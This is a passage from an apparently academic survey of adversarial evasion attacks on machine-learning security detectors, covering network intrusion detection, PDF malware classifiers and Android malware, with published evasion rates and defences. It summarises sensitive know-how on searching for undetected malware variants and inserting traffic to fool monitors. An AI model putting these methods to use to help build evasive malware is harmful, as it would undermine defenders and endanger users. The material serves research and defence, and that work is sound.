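The normaliser converts each stream to a standard form before the monitor reads it, so the monitor gives the same answer to all streams with the same standard form, whatever its rules are. The same holds for a detector that reads program code after a tool has converted it to a standard version. In the example, the normaliser drops the damaged Q, so the monitor reads FIRE whether or not the sender added the Q.

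This guarantee covers only the ambiguities that the normaliser removes. For instance, a web server may return the same page for two spellings of an address, but a normaliser that works on packets leaves both spellings unchanged. The two requests therefore have different standard forms, and the monitor may catch only one of them.

Normalisation also has drawbacks that passive monitoring avoids. All traffic has to pass through the normaliser, which adds delay and can cut the connection if it fails. To check that a repeated packet matches the original, the normaliser has to store data that the receiver has not yet acknowledged, and an attacker can try to fill that memory. After a restart, it has no record of connections that are already open.

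A normaliser can also break legitimate traffic. Tools that trace a route through a network send packets with low router counters to learn where they expire. If the normaliser raises these counters so that every packet reaches the receiver, the tools stop working.

### Flow records and traffic that someone can send

Many newer monitors do not read the contents of packets, because encryption hides them and inspecting every packet takes a lot of computing power. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2021) describes the shift to flow records, which summarise an exchange between two computers by measures such as its duration and the number of bytes sent. A learned classifier then labels each record.

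This kind of detector ignores packet contents, so hiding the word FIRE from it achieves nothing. Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) found in *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* that older attacks, which mostly manipulate contents, had almost no effect on these systems. But such a detector also tends to miss every version of an attack whose harm lies in the contents, such as a malicious database command in an ordinary-looking web request. It is better suited to attacks that rely on volume or repetition, such as floods, scans and password guessing.

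An attacker can still try to change the statistics, but, as with files, an altered feature vector may not correspond to anything she could send. Suppose a flow has 10 packets in 2 seconds, a rate of 5 packets per second. An algorithm that edits the feature vector may find that lowering only the rate to 4 gets a benign label, but a flow with 10 packets in 2 seconds can't have that rate. The attacker could get a rate of 4 by stretching the flow to 2.5 seconds, but that would also change the gaps between packets, and the combined changes might raise the score.

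*Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues, 2026) sorts 13 common flow features by how much control an attacker has over them. She can directly set the duration, the number of packets sent and the number of bytes sent. Five more features, such as the total number of packets and the rates, depend partly on those three. She cannot change the remaining five, which include the packets and bytes that the target sends back.

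### Searching over real traffic

Han and colleagues designed their attack to account for the difference between feature vectors and actual traffic. Their main target was Kitsune, then a state-of-the-art detector, which keeps running statistics on the size, number and timing of packets. Its neural networks reconstruct these statistics, and larger reconstruction errors produce higher anomaly scores.

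The attack first looks for a target vector $f^*$, close to the vector of the malicious traffic but on the benign side of a surrogate classifier. A neural network generates such targets. They need not correspond to real traffic, because they serve only to guide a second search, this time over traffic. If $t$ is the original traffic, $M(t)$ the set of permitted alterations and $\phi$ the attacker's version of the feature extraction, this search solves

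$$\min_{\hat t \,\in\, M(t)} \; \lVert \phi(\hat t) - f^* \rVert.$$

The search keeps a group of candidate streams and repeatedly moves each one towards both its own best version so far and the group's best.

The attacker must keep every original packet in its original order, but may change the time between packets and add extra ones that the receiver should ignore, such as packets with sequence numbers outside the expected range. Adding these packets is insertion in Ptacek and Newsham's sense, since the detector counts them and the receiver discards them. A normaliser in front of the detector might remove many of them, but Han and colleagues did not test one as a defence. In the main experiments, the attacker could add up to one packet for every two original ones and take up to five times as long.

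The table gives the share of originally flagged traffic that Kitsune no longer flagged after the changes. The attacker has no knowledge of the classifier and never sees its outputs.

| Traffic | Attacker knows all the features | Attacker knows none of them |
|---|---|---|
| Botnet scanning for devices to infect | 99.42% | 83.46% |
| Fuzzing (sending malformed input to find flaws) | 98.69% | 82.68% |
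| Port scan | 97.66% | 35.56% |
| Flood using the SSDP protocol | 78.53% | 53.19% |
| Password guessing | 71.81% | 49.50% |
| Distributed flood | 55.94% | 33.06% |

The evasion rate exceeds 97% in half the cases, but only when the attacker knows exactly which features the detector computes. When the attacker lacks that knowledge, the port scan's evasion rate falls from among the highest to among the lowest. Han and colleagues still conclude that even a weak attacker can get a considerable portion of malicious traffic past the detector.

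These rates count packets rather than whole attacks. By the reported figures, Kitsune flagged about 7,400 of the 8,079 malicious packets in the botnet test before the alteration, so a rate of 99.42% leaves around 43 packets still flagged. A single alert might be enough to expose the infected computer. But the reported precision of 98% implies roughly 150 false alarms in the same traffic, so an analyst could overlook the 43. A rate for whole attacks would depend on how the operator groups and investigates alerts.

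Han and colleagues also replayed the altered traffic against simulated targets to check whether the attacks still worked. The botnet made the same 8,500 scans and found the same eight devices, but took 2.364 seconds instead of 0.795. The port scan found the same three open ports but took about four times as long. The password-guessing traffic still contained all 60 attempts, but the researchers could not check whether the attack would have succeeded because they did not know the real password.

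Equivalence is harder to establish for the floods, because slowing them down cut the bandwidth of the SSDP flood by 39% and that of the distributed flood by 36%. Han and colleagues accept this because it stays within the attacker's budget. But a flood works by exhausting its target, and one that overwhelms a server at 107 megabits per second may not do so at 68. If equivalence requires the receiver to end in the same state, the replay is good evidence of it for the scans, but it remains uncertain for the floods.

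Detectors other than Kitsune were also vulnerable. Han and colleagues tested combinations of six classifiers and two feature sets on the botnet and distributed-flood traffic, and evasion rates ranged from 17.71% to 99.42%. Flow-based features were somewhat more robust overall, though not for every classifier. Switching to them cut the botnet's evasion rate from 99.42% to 38.89% with Kitsune's neural networks but raised it from 40.31% to 84.62% with a support vector machine.

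Their defence simulates the attack and removes the 20% of features that it moves most easily towards the benign target. They report that this cut the evasion rate by more than 50% in most cases and changed the F1-score, which combines precision and detection rate, by no more than 5%. Retraining Kitsune on adversarial feature vectors worked less well, because it made good targets harder to generate but left the easily moved features in place.

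### What an attacker can really control

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that most published attacks on network detectors give the attacker powers she is unlikely to have. They examine five: access to the training data, knowledge of the features, knowledge of the trained model, feedback from the detector, and the ability to alter real traffic or the feature vector. In the most realistic case, the attacker already controls a computer inside the network, changes real traffic, and can guess some of the features, but gets no feedback and has no access to the training data.

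Feedback is particularly hard for an attacker to get, because a monitor sends its alerts to the security staff. She could learn something if the system automatically blocked the traffic it flagged, but every query to the real system risks setting off some other alarm. If she instead bought the same commercial product and tested her own copy, she would need to know how the target uses it.

Only five of the nearly 40 entries in a survey of attacks published up to March 2021 alter real traffic. The rest edit feature vectors, which in practice would require the attacker to control the part of the detector that computes them. The survey lists a 2020 version of Han and colleagues' attack as needing hundreds of queries, but the published version needs none.

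Apruzzese and colleagues judge one 2019 attack "very realistic" because it alters packets and assumes only partial knowledge of the features. That attack lowered detection from 99.9% to 70%. They rate another attack, which evaded botnet detectors almost 80% of the time, as less feasible because it needed feedback on dozens of queries.

Five years later, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, a draft dated 31 March, take a harder line. Reviewing attacks published since 2022, they require a practical attack to work without inside knowledge of the model, to alter real packets, and to keep both the connection and the attack working. They find three routes that come close, and a difficulty with each:

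- Random padding needs no knowledge of the detector, but it can make malicious traffic easier to detect.
- An attacker can infer the detector's behaviour from signs such as response times and processor use, but these also vary with network load, and collecting them requires long access to the network.
- An attacker can train a surrogate model, but the example they examine, a 2023 botnet attack, assumes access to half of the target's training data.

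Two of their more general objections are weaker. They write that existing attacks on real traffic lack any check that the altered traffic is still malicious, but Han and colleagues published such a check in 2021, before the period the review covers. They also object that a receiver discards packets with faulty headers, so tampering with a header destroys the packet's function. That is a problem for an attacker who alters the packets that carry the attack, but an insertion attack relies on the receiver discarding the inserted packets.

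### Detectors that keep retraining

elShehaby and Matrawy provide new evidence about retraining. Operators update learned detectors because normal traffic changes, so an attacker may prepare her traffic against a model that is no longer in use. To test this, they trained three detectors on a public dataset of 2018 network traffic and retrained them daily on a mixture of old and new data. They computed attacks from the first day's model and applied them to the models of the first, second and third days. The attacker knew everything about the first model and could edit feature vectors directly.

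The table shows the share of malicious records that each detector caught under projected gradient descent, one of the three attack algorithms used. This algorithm repeatedly follows the gradient in small steps.

| Detector | Before the attack | Same day | After one retraining | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected neural network | 100% | 50.1% | 89.6% | 86.1% |
| Linear support vector machine | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
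| Convolutional neural network | 100% | 92.0% | 96.9% | 98.2% |

Retraining clearly weakened the old attacks, even though the new training data contained no adversarial examples. elShehaby and Matrawy mostly discuss accuracy, which makes the convolutional network look much more vulnerable than the table does. Its accuracy fell to 58.4% on the first day, but it missed only 8% of the malicious records. The researchers altered benign records as well as malicious ones, and most of the network's errors were false alarms.

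elShehaby and Matrawy argue that since the simplest form of retraining hampers an attacker with full knowledge, it should hamper a weaker one even more, but this does not follow. An attack that closely follows one model's gradient may depend on details of that model and fail when they change, while an attacker who expects the target model to differ can look for modifications that work on many models. Han and colleagues' attack runs without access to the target model's gradients. elShehaby and Matrawy themselves expect retraining to have little effect on random padding, because padding does not use gradients.

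The test also reuses altered records computed for an earlier model. It does not look for other versions of the same attacks that the retrained model fails to detect, so it does not show that retraining prevents evasion. The data cover three days and come from one dataset, which elShehaby and Matrawy agree has labelling errors, so they do not show how the effect would develop over months.

Retraining can also turn some detected inputs into misses. In the table, the fully connected network caught slightly fewer altered records after the second retraining than after the first. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, regular retraining may also let an attacker inside the network indirectly influence the training data, although she could not be sure the detector would learn from her traffic.

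elShehaby and Matrawy do not claim that evasion cannot harm network detectors, and they say that the three routes could be "lethal" despite their limitations. Their practical concern is that unrealistic attacks lead operators to pay for defences they may not need.

### A feasibility study on connected devices

Debicha and colleagues test whether an outsider could evade detectors that protect Internet of Things networks, which connect devices such as household appliances and industrial sensors. In their scenario, the attacker uses public information to build a network similar to the target's, records its traffic and trains a surrogate detector. She then looks for malicious flows that the surrogate labels benign and sends the corresponding traffic to the real target.

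The search moves only the duration, the number of packets sent and the number of bytes sent. For each of these features $f$, let $x_0(f)$ be its original value and $M_b(f)$ its average over benign flows. In simplified form, step $t$ tries

$$x_t(f) = \text{Project}\big[\,x_0(f) + c\,t\,(M_b(f) - x_0(f))\,\big],$$

where $c$ is a small constant. The flow moves a little further towards the benign average at each step, and the projection brings impossible values back into the permitted range and keeps related features consistent. At every step, the algorithm tries all seven combinations of the three features, starting with single ones, and stops as soon as the surrogate answers "benign". It does not need the target's gradients or any feedback from it.

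Debicha and colleagues report successful evasion on two public datasets, BoT-IoT and ToN-IoT, which come from test networks at a university in Canberra. The researchers give half of each dataset to the attacker and half to the defender, instead of having the attacker rebuild the network from public information. The attacker never sees the defender's records, but hers come from the same devices and the same simulated attacks. A surrogate trained on a rebuilt network would probably resemble the target less, so this setup may overstate how well the attack transfers.

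The altered traffic is also less certain to be equivalent to the original than in Han and colleagues' study. The projection keeps the numbers in a flow record possible and consistent, but two valid records can come from streams that leave the receiver in different states. The permitted changes include withholding a packet. If that packet carried part of a command, the altered flow might look benign because the attack no longer works.

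Debicha and colleagues defend the main detector by placing a second one in front of it to filter out altered traffic. The second detector combines 13 small classifiers, one for each flow feature, and gives more weight to those that performed better on separate evaluation data. They report that it catches most of the altered traffic, but they trained it on flows produced by their own attack, so this result does not show how well it would handle a different attack.

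## PDF malware and the search for an undetected variant

Researchers can automate the whole search for an undetected variant of a malicious PDF, because they can open each altered file in a vulnerable reader and record whether the attack still works. When they alter network traffic, they often have to guess. Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) ran such a search against two detectors in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, and Dang and colleagues repeated it a year later with less information from the detectors. The measurements are now mainly of historical interest, since the detectors date from 2012 and 2013 and the malicious files attack an old version of Adobe Reader on Windows XP. But both studies set out the steps of an evasion attack unusually clearly.

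### The search loop

The search starts from a seed and goes through five steps.

1. Make several dozen variants of the seed by changing it at random.
2. Ask an oracle whether each variant still does what the seed did.
3. Ask the detector for its score on each variant.
4. Stop if the oracle confirms a variant that the detector labels benign.
5. Otherwise, keep the most promising variants, change them again and return to step 2.

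Xu and colleagues use genetic programming, a form of trial and error modelled on mutation and natural selection. Each random change deletes an object from the PDF, inserts one from a harmless PDF, or replaces an existing object with a harmless one. Because the changes are random, only the choice of which variants to keep guides the search.

That choice depends on a fitness value. If $s(x')$ is the score of variant $x'$ and the detector raises an alert above 0.5, then

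$$F(x') = \begin{cases} 0.5 - s(x') & \text{if the oracle confirms } x', \\ \text{the lowest possible value} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A positive value means the search has succeeded. Suppose a seed scores 0.98 and the first round yields three variants.

| Variant | Score | Still malicious? | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | yes | −0.45 |
| B | 0.20 | no | lowest |
| C | 0.80 | yes | −0.30 |

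B has the lowest score, but it no longer does any harm, so the detector is right to let it through. The search replaces B with the seed or with a good earlier variant, because further random changes would almost never restore the lost behaviour. C is the best of the three. If another change brings its score down to 0.45 and the oracle confirms that it is still malicious, its fitness is 0.05 and the search ends. The detector catches the seed, so the final file is an evading input if the oracle is right.

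The attacker needs to see the detector's scores but doesn't need to know how they are computed. This was a realistic assumption for PDFrate, one of the two detectors. *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2014) describes PDFrate as an online service that returned an estimated probability of malice for any file a visitor submitted. Xu and colleagues ran their attack on local copies, so no operator could notice the stream of similar files or adapt the detector to it.

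### Two detectors and 500 seeds

PDFrate consists of 1,000 decision trees, and its score is the share of trees that classify the file as malicious. Its features include counts of keywords, the sizes and positions of objects, and metadata such as the author's name. Xu and colleagues used a public reimplementation with the 135 features, out of 202, that PDFrate's developers had documented.

The other detector, Hidost, is a nonlinear support vector machine with 6,087 yes-or-no features, each recording whether the file contains a particular path through the hierarchy of objects. Šrndić and Laskov had found this detector very hard to evade in 2013.

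The seeds came from a public archive of 10,980 malicious PDFs. The researchers excluded most of them because they showed no network activity in the sandbox, an isolated virtual machine. After unpacking and rebuilding, 1,384 files remained. PDFrate detected 1,378 of these and Hidost only 502. The 500 that both detected became the seeds. Xu and colleagues argue that this selection should not bias the result, since most of the losses came from their test environment and a malware author could build a better environment for her own file.

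| | PDFrate | Hidost |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds for which the search succeeded | 500 of 500 | 500 of 500 |
| Undetected variants found | 16,985 | 2,859 |
| Average time per seed | 16 minutes | 5 minutes |

The experiment ran on one desktop computer and took less than six days for PDFrate and about two for Hidost. The sandbox accounted for more than nine-tenths of that time. At 1,000 files an hour, that is roughly 250 sandbox runs per seed for PDFrate and 80 for Hidost. These averages are slightly low for an attacker with a single file, because the program saved sequences of changes that had worked on one seed and tried them on the next.

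Tong, Li and colleagues did not reproduce the perfect result against Hidost. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017; final version 2019), they found a programming error that had caused the attack software to evaluate the wrong feature vectors. After correcting it, they ran the attack on 100 of the seeds against a copy of Hidost they had trained themselves, and it failed on 16. An evasion rate of 84% is still very high. The same error might also explain why Hidost caught so few of the 1,384 files before the attack, though Tong and colleagues do not discuss this. Another possible reason is that the archive differed from Hidost's training data.

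### What the successful variants revealed

For one seed, inserting pages from a harmless document lowered PDFrate's score from 0.998 to 0.43. The file grew from 36,028 to 503,739 bytes, from 1 page to 68, and from 0 fonts to 70. Any definition of evasion limited to small perturbations would exclude this change, even though the malicious part of the file worked as before.

The font count mattered most. Xu and colleagues explain that an attack on the PDF reader needs no text, so malware authors had not included any, whereas almost every benign document has some. PDFrate had therefore learned to treat a lack of fonts as a sign of malware. This rule was accurate on the test data, but it depended on the habits of malware authors rather than on how the attack worked. Metadata played a similar role for Hidost, since ordinary software adds it automatically and people who build malicious files by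 hand tend to leave it out.

Inserting one page was enough to get variants of 155 seeds past PDFrate. The search needed at most 45 changes for 400 of the 500 seeds and between 48 and 354 for the other 100, most of which had higher scores to begin with. The number of changes overstates the difficulty, because a random search also collects changes that do nothing. For example, one sequence of 85 changes against Hidost altered only 23 features.

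Earlier researchers, including Biggio and colleagues in their experiment, had assumed that an attacker could add objects to a PDF but could not safely remove them. Of the 2,859 variants that evaded Hidost, 2,098 had lost at least one feature, yet the sandbox still recorded their malicious behaviour. The other 761 only added features, the kind of attack Hidost's developers believed it could resist.

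Xu and colleagues also tested each detector on the variants that had evaded the other. The variants that evaded Hidost also evaded PDFrate for 388 seeds (77.6%), but those that evaded PDFrate also evaded Hidost for only two. Changing a file's structure to evade Hidost also changes the counts, sizes and positions that PDFrate measures, whereas the changes that evaded PDFrate had little effect on Hidost's structural features. An attacker with a copy of Hidost could therefore have evaded PDFrate for most seeds without querying PDFrate.

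### Searching with only "accept" or "reject"

Xu and colleagues suggested that hiding a detector's scores might make their method infeasible. Dang and colleagues tested this with an attacker who sees only whether the detector accepts or rejects a file. For example, she might email test files to her own account and check which ones arrive, though the provider could block her after a limited number.

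If the detector gives no score, an attacker can't tell which of two rejected variants is closer to being accepted. Dang and colleagues get around this by making a long series of random changes to a file. The malice-flipping distance, $m$, is the number of changes after which the file first stops being malicious. The reject-flipping distance, $r$, is the number after which the detector first accepts it. If $r < m$, the detector accepts the file while it is still malicious, so the attacker has found an undetected variant. Usually the file stops being malicious first. For one seed tested against Hidost, $m$ averaged 42 and $r$ averaged 60.

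The difference $m - r$ then substitutes for the missing score. Suppose one chain has $m = 42$ and $r = 60$, and another has $m = 48$ and $r = 52$. The differences are −18 and −4, so the second chain came closer to producing an accepted file before the file stopped being malicious. The search returns to a point three-quarters of the way to that loss, here after 36 changes, where the file is still malicious, and starts new random chains from there. It follows 20 chains per round and keeps the best five starting points, until some chain produces a file that is accepted while still malicious.

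If a broken file never becomes malicious again, the attacker can find where a chain breaks by testing the middle file, then the middle of whichever half contains the break, and so on. A chain of 80 changes then needs about seven sandbox tests instead of 80. If a broken file does become malicious again, the search may give a wrong result for that chain but can continue with the others.

On the same 500 seeds, this search succeeded every time against both detectors. It needed fewer than 500 queries to PDFrate for most seeds. Following random chains without the guidance took about three times as many queries.

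Dang and colleagues then made the detectors stricter by lowering the score at which they reject a file, and capped the attacker at 2,500 queries per seed. They also ran Xu and colleagues' method under the same cap, without letting it reuse sequences from other seeds. The table shows the share of seeds for which each search succeeded.

| Detector | Unguided chains | Xu and colleagues, using scores | Dang and colleagues, accept or reject only |
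|---|---|---|---|
| PDFrate, threshold 0.45 | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| PDFrate, threshold 0.35 | 5% | 26% | 35% |
| Hidost, threshold −0.75 instead of 0 | 8% | 50% | 62% |

At a PDFrate threshold of 0.40, Dang and colleagues' own method succeeded on 68% of seeds. Surprisingly, the attacker who sees less does better. Dang and colleagues attribute this to the two distances, which combine information from the sandbox and the detector, while Xu and colleagues' fitness value uses the sandbox only to discard broken files. Xu and colleagues' method therefore ranks a variant that is one change away from breaking as highly as a sturdier one with the same score.

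Dang and colleagues say only that lowering the threshold is worth investigating as a defence. It cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 35%, and PDFrate's developers had reported about the same accuracy for any threshold between 0.2 and 0.8. But the 35% depends on the query cap, and an attacker with more queries might succeed on more seeds. Dang and colleagues also didn't measure false alarms at the lower thresholds, and a change too small to show up in overall accuracy can still add many of them. They also suggest that a detector could store the files it receives and look for clusters of similar ones, since a successful search usually takes hundreds of queries.

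### Features that a malicious file has to keep

Retraining is the more common defence. The defender attacks her own detector, adds the successful variants to the training data with the label "malicious", retrains, and repeats until the attack finds no new variants that succeed. Running a sandbox search in every round is slow, so researchers usually simulate the attacker by editing feature vectors. Tong and colleagues asked whether a detector trained on simulated edits withstands an attack with real files.

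Their simulated attacker starts from the vector $x_M$ of a malicious file and looks for a vector $x$ that minimises

$$f(x) + \lambda \lVert x - x_M \rVert^2,$$

where $f$ is the detector's score and $\lambda$ sets the price of each change. The trouble is that the edits can include impossible ones. If a PDF does its harm through a script, deleting the feature that records the script lowers the score, but the corresponding real file would be harmless.

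Tong and colleagues therefore look for conserved features, which an attacker cannot change individually without destroying the malicious behaviour. They delete one object at a time from a malicious PDF and open the result in the sandbox. If the malicious behaviour disappears, they put a harmless object in the same place and test again. A feature counts as conserved for that file only if deletion and replacement each stop the attack. They then merge the lists of conserved features from many files and drop any feature that was dispensable at least three times as often as it was essential.

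Only eight of the 6,087 features in the 2013 version of Hidost, the one that Xu and colleagues attacked, were conserved. Four concern embedded scripts directly, and the others include the list of pages, which benign documents also have. A conserved feature is therefore not necessarily a good sign that a file is malicious, and ordinary statistical selection does not find all eight. When Tong and colleagues used a standard method to choose the eight most useful features, only three were conserved, and the method had to select 510 features to include all eight conserved ones.

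A detector that used only the eight conserved features withstood Xu and colleagues' search completely. However, at a setting where it flagged 4% of harmless files, it missed 11% of ordinary malicious ones, which is far too many errors for practical use. Tong and colleagues instead kept all the features and added one condition to the simulated attack:

$$x_i = x_{M,i} \quad \text{for every conserved feature } i.$$

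The table shows the share of 100 test seeds for which Xu and colleagues' search failed. Higher numbers are better for the defender. "Real variants" means that the defender retrained on files from that same search.

| Detector | Original | Retrained on real variants | Retrained on simulated edits | Simulated edits, conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidost, 2013 version | 16% | 96% | 62% | 87% |
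| Hidost, 2016 version | 2% | 98% | 70% | 100% |
| PDFrate, numerical features | 2% | 96% | 100% | not defined |
| PDFrate, yes-or-no features | 100% | no retraining needed | 100% | 100% |

Holding the conserved features fixed clearly helped both versions of Hidost. It also reduced the loss of performance on ordinary files, which had been considerable at low false-positive rates. This is probably because unrestricted edits produce feature vectors of files that could do no harm, and retraining teaches the detector to flag them anyway. With the restriction, the detector learns to flag vectors that keep the features the attack needs, however much the rest of the file changes.

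The choice of conserved features matters, though the evidence is mixed. When Tong and colleagues fixed only the features that involve scripts, as an expert might have done, the 2013 version of Hidost withstood the search for all 100 seeds. The 2016 version withstood it for only 53%, a lower rate than with no features fixed.

Retraining on real variants gave excellent protection against the attack that had produced them, but much less against others. Tong and colleagues tried five more attacks, including MalGAN, which uses a neural network to choose features to add. In most cases, the detectors retrained on real variants failed against MalGAN on every seed, while those retrained with conserved features fixed caught everything. The real variants came from 40 seeds and one search program, so the detectors retrained on them may have learned to recognise the kinds of files that this program tends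 to produce. The simulated attacker used in the other retraining could change almost any feature, so it produced a wider range of examples.

Another attack disguised the names of certain objects so that a PDF reader could still interpret them but PDFrate's feature extraction could not. Network attacks exploit the same kind of mismatch when a monitor interprets packets differently from the receiver. The attack always evaded the detector that relied only on conserved features, because the extraction no longer registered features that the file still had. The yes-or-no version of PDFrate, retrained with conserved features fixed, still caught 98%. Detectors retrained on plain simulated edits did just as well against this attack, so keeping conserved features fixed cannot fully explain the better generalisation.

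Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, moved from testing against particular attacks to proving that certain changes cannot work. One property to be proved is that inserting any number of pages from harmless documents into a malicious PDF never changes the verdict to benign. Such a proof rules out the kind of change that had been enough for 155 of Xu and colleagues' seeds. It shows that the detector's verdict is constant over part of an equivalence class, but other variants in the class can still evade detection. Attackers did evade Chen and colleagues' detector, though they needed up to 21 times as many basic changes to the file as for the comparison models.

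### What the sandbox confirms

All the evasion rates in the sandbox experiments depend on the oracle. Xu and colleagues' sandbox opens a file in one version of Adobe Reader and records which internet hosts it tries to reach and which web addresses it requests. The oracle confirms a variant if this record matches the seed's. Let $B(x)$ be everything a file does when someone opens it, and $b(x)$ this network record. Setting chance variation aside,

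$$B(x') = B(x) \quad \Rightarrow \quad b(x') = b(x),$$

but the reverse does not hold. Two files can contact the same hosts and do different things to the computer's disk, or behave differently in another version of the reader. The sandbox also has no real internet connection. A simulated network answers each request with a dummy file, so the malware that the PDF tries to download never runs.

For these seeds, a matching record is still fairly strong evidence. They are designed to take over the PDF reader and fetch more malware, and the requests show that the injected code ran. Xu and colleagues also tried a tool that looks for malicious code without checking that it works in a real PDF reader. The tool classified many variants as malicious that would have done nothing, so relying on it would have inflated the evasion rate.

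The record can also vary by chance between runs of the same file. Xu and colleagues opened every seed ten times, and on average the most common record appeared in 95% of the runs. For the least consistent seed, it appeared in only half. Comparing single runs can therefore fail to count a file as equivalent even to itself. These errors mostly work against the attacker, because they can make the search discard a variant that works.

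Dang and colleagues' definition does not compare a variant with its seed. Treating it as a relation between files would put all malicious PDFs in one class, and every miss would then count as evading once the detector caught a single malicious file. Their experiments come closer to equivalence than the definition does, because the tester checks for the same kind of network record as Xu and colleagues' oracle, and random changes are much more likely to break an attack than to create a new one. The more realistic risk is that a variant keeps only part of the harm. For example, one sample that Xu and colleagues describe downloads four further pieces of malware. A variant that downloads only one of them is still malicious but not equivalent to the original.

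Tong and colleagues tested an attack called reverse mimicry, in which the attacker inserts malicious code into a harmless document, so the oracle has no malicious seed file to compare with. They took 500 such files from earlier work and kept the 376 in which their sandbox observed malicious behaviour. That behaviour shows the files are harmful, so a detector that passes them has made an error. To count any of them as an evading input, one would also have to find another PDF that does the same harm and that the detector catches.

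## Android malware and equivalence checked by tests

The sandbox in the PDF experiments compares files only by the requests they send over the network. A more general method is to choose a set of tests and treat two programs as equivalent if they give the same result on every test. In 2020, Pierazzi and co-authors used this method in a framework for attacks that alter real objects, and applied it to malicious Android apps. Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]*, later revised and extended the work.

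### Four constraints on an attack

Let $z$ be a malicious app and $T(z)$ the same app after a sequence of changes $T$. The framework places four constraints on the attack:

- Available transformations: the attacker can use only changes from a specified set, such as adding code to an app or altering pixels in an image.
- Preserved semantics: the altered object has to behave like the original on a set of automated tests.
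- Plausibility: the altered object has to look realistic to a person who inspects it.
- Robustness to preprocessing: the changes have to survive any cleaning the defender is likely to do before classification, such as compressing an image or deleting unused code from a program. If $A$ is such a cleaning step, then $A(T(z)) = T(z)$.

Pierazzi and co-authors used the constraints to compare attacks in different areas. The table shows how four of these attacks meet them.

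| Object | Available changes | Why the meaning should survive | Why the result is plausible | Cleaning it survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | altering pixels | the change is small | people do not notice it | none considered |
| Audio | adding noise | the noise is quiet | it resembles background noise | random noise, MP3 compression |
| PDFs (Xu and colleagues) | adding and removing objects | the sandbox records the same network behaviour | a PDF reader can open the file | none; a defender could ignore fonts, for example |
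| Android apps (Pierazzi and co-authors) | adding code from benign apps | the added code never runs | the code comes from real apps | removal of unused code |

Of the four constraints, only preserved semantics corresponds to a condition in the definition of an evading input. An app whose disguise any analyst would notice is still evading if the detector misses it and catches an equivalent. Plausibility matters if the detection pipeline includes an analyst, and preprocessing matters if the pipeline includes it. For example, if the pipeline deletes unused code before classification, an app disguised only with unused code returns to its detected form and does not evade that pipeline. A traffic normaliser has a similar effect when it removes an inserted packet.

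### Equivalence relative to a set of tests

Let $\Upsilon$ be the set of tests, and write $[\![z]\!]^{\tau}$ for the result of running program $z$ on test $\tau$. Two programs are equivalent relative to $\Upsilon$ if

$$[\![z]\!]^{\tau} = [\![z']\!]^{\tau} \quad \text{for every } \tau \in \Upsilon.$$

This relation sorts programs into separate classes, as the definition of an evading input requires. Each program has one list of results, and two programs belong to the same class exactly when their lists match. A chain of small steps therefore cannot drift out of the class, as it can with a similarity score for paraphrases. (This assumes that a program gives the same result each time it runs a test, which was not always true of the PDFs in the sandbox.)

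However, matching test results do not guarantee that two programs always behave alike. For example, a program that doubles a number and one that squares it give the same results if the only tests use the inputs 0 and 2.

| Input | Doubling program | Squaring program | In the test set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | yes |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | no |

The programs agree on both tests but differ on almost every other number. With malware, the untested case might be a particular phone model or time of day. Tests on a fully charged phone would not distinguish an original app that steals the user's contacts on every phone from an altered version that does so only when the battery is more than half full.

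Adding the input 3 to the tests separates the two programs. A new test can split a class but never merge two, so stricter testing can turn an apparent evading input into a uniform miss. With no tests, all programs count as equivalent, whether harmful or harmless. No finite set of tests is enough to establish equivalence for all programs, and no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs always behave alike.

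An attacker can also argue for equivalence from how she made the change. If she adds code that never runs, the app should do what it did before, even in situations that nobody tested. This argument fails if the software that makes the change has a bug.

### The inverse feature-mapping problem

An attacker who has found a feature vector with a benign score must still build an app with that vector. Researchers call this the inverse feature-mapping problem. The function $\phi$ that extracts a vector $x = \phi(z)$ from an app $z$ usually has no inverse, since many apps can share one vector. The attacker also cannot follow a gradient through $\phi$, because small changes to a program do not produce smooth changes in its features.

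Even if she knows which feature to add, the code that provides it may bring others along. A function may need a library, a permission or a web address to work. Pierazzi and co-authors call these extra changes side-effect features. If $\delta$ is the change the attacker wants and $\eta$ the vector of side effects, the altered app has the vector

$$\phi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta.$$

Suppose a detector uses three yes-or-no features. They record whether the app can send text messages, whether it contains a settings screen common in benign apps, and whether it contains the address of a certain advertising server. The detector raises an alert if the score

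$$h(x) = 2x_1 - 1.5x_2 + 0.8x_3 - 1$$

is above zero. The malicious app can send text messages but has neither of the other features.

| | Vector | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original app, $x$ | (1, 0, 0) | 1.0 | alert |
| What the attacker wants, $x + \delta$ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.5 | no alert |
| What she gets, $x + \delta + \eta$ | (1, 1, 1) | 0.3 | alert |

The attacker wanted to add only the settings screen, so $\delta = (0, 1, 0)$. The screen's code also contained the server's address, so $\eta = (0, 0, 1)$, which added 0.8 to the score and kept it above zero. If the address had a weight of −0.8 instead, the final score would have been −1.3, and the side effect would have helped her.

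Side effects also depend on the app that receives the code. If the malware had already contained the server's address, adding the screen would have changed only the second feature. An attacker therefore cannot always measure the side effects of a piece of code once and assume they will be the same in every app.

If $x + \delta$ has the lowest score that any permitted change can produce, side effects can only leave the score unchanged or raise it. If an attacker instead stops just below the threshold, a side effect may lower her app's score further or push it back over the threshold.

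### A necessary condition and a sufficient one

Pierazzi and co-authors prove two theorems about when altering the vector leads to a successful attack on the real object. Let $\Omega$ be the set of permitted changes to the vector, chosen broadly enough to include every change that a valid alteration of the object could cause. A successful attack on the object requires that

$$\text{there is some } \delta \in \Omega \text{ with } h(x + \delta) < 0.$$

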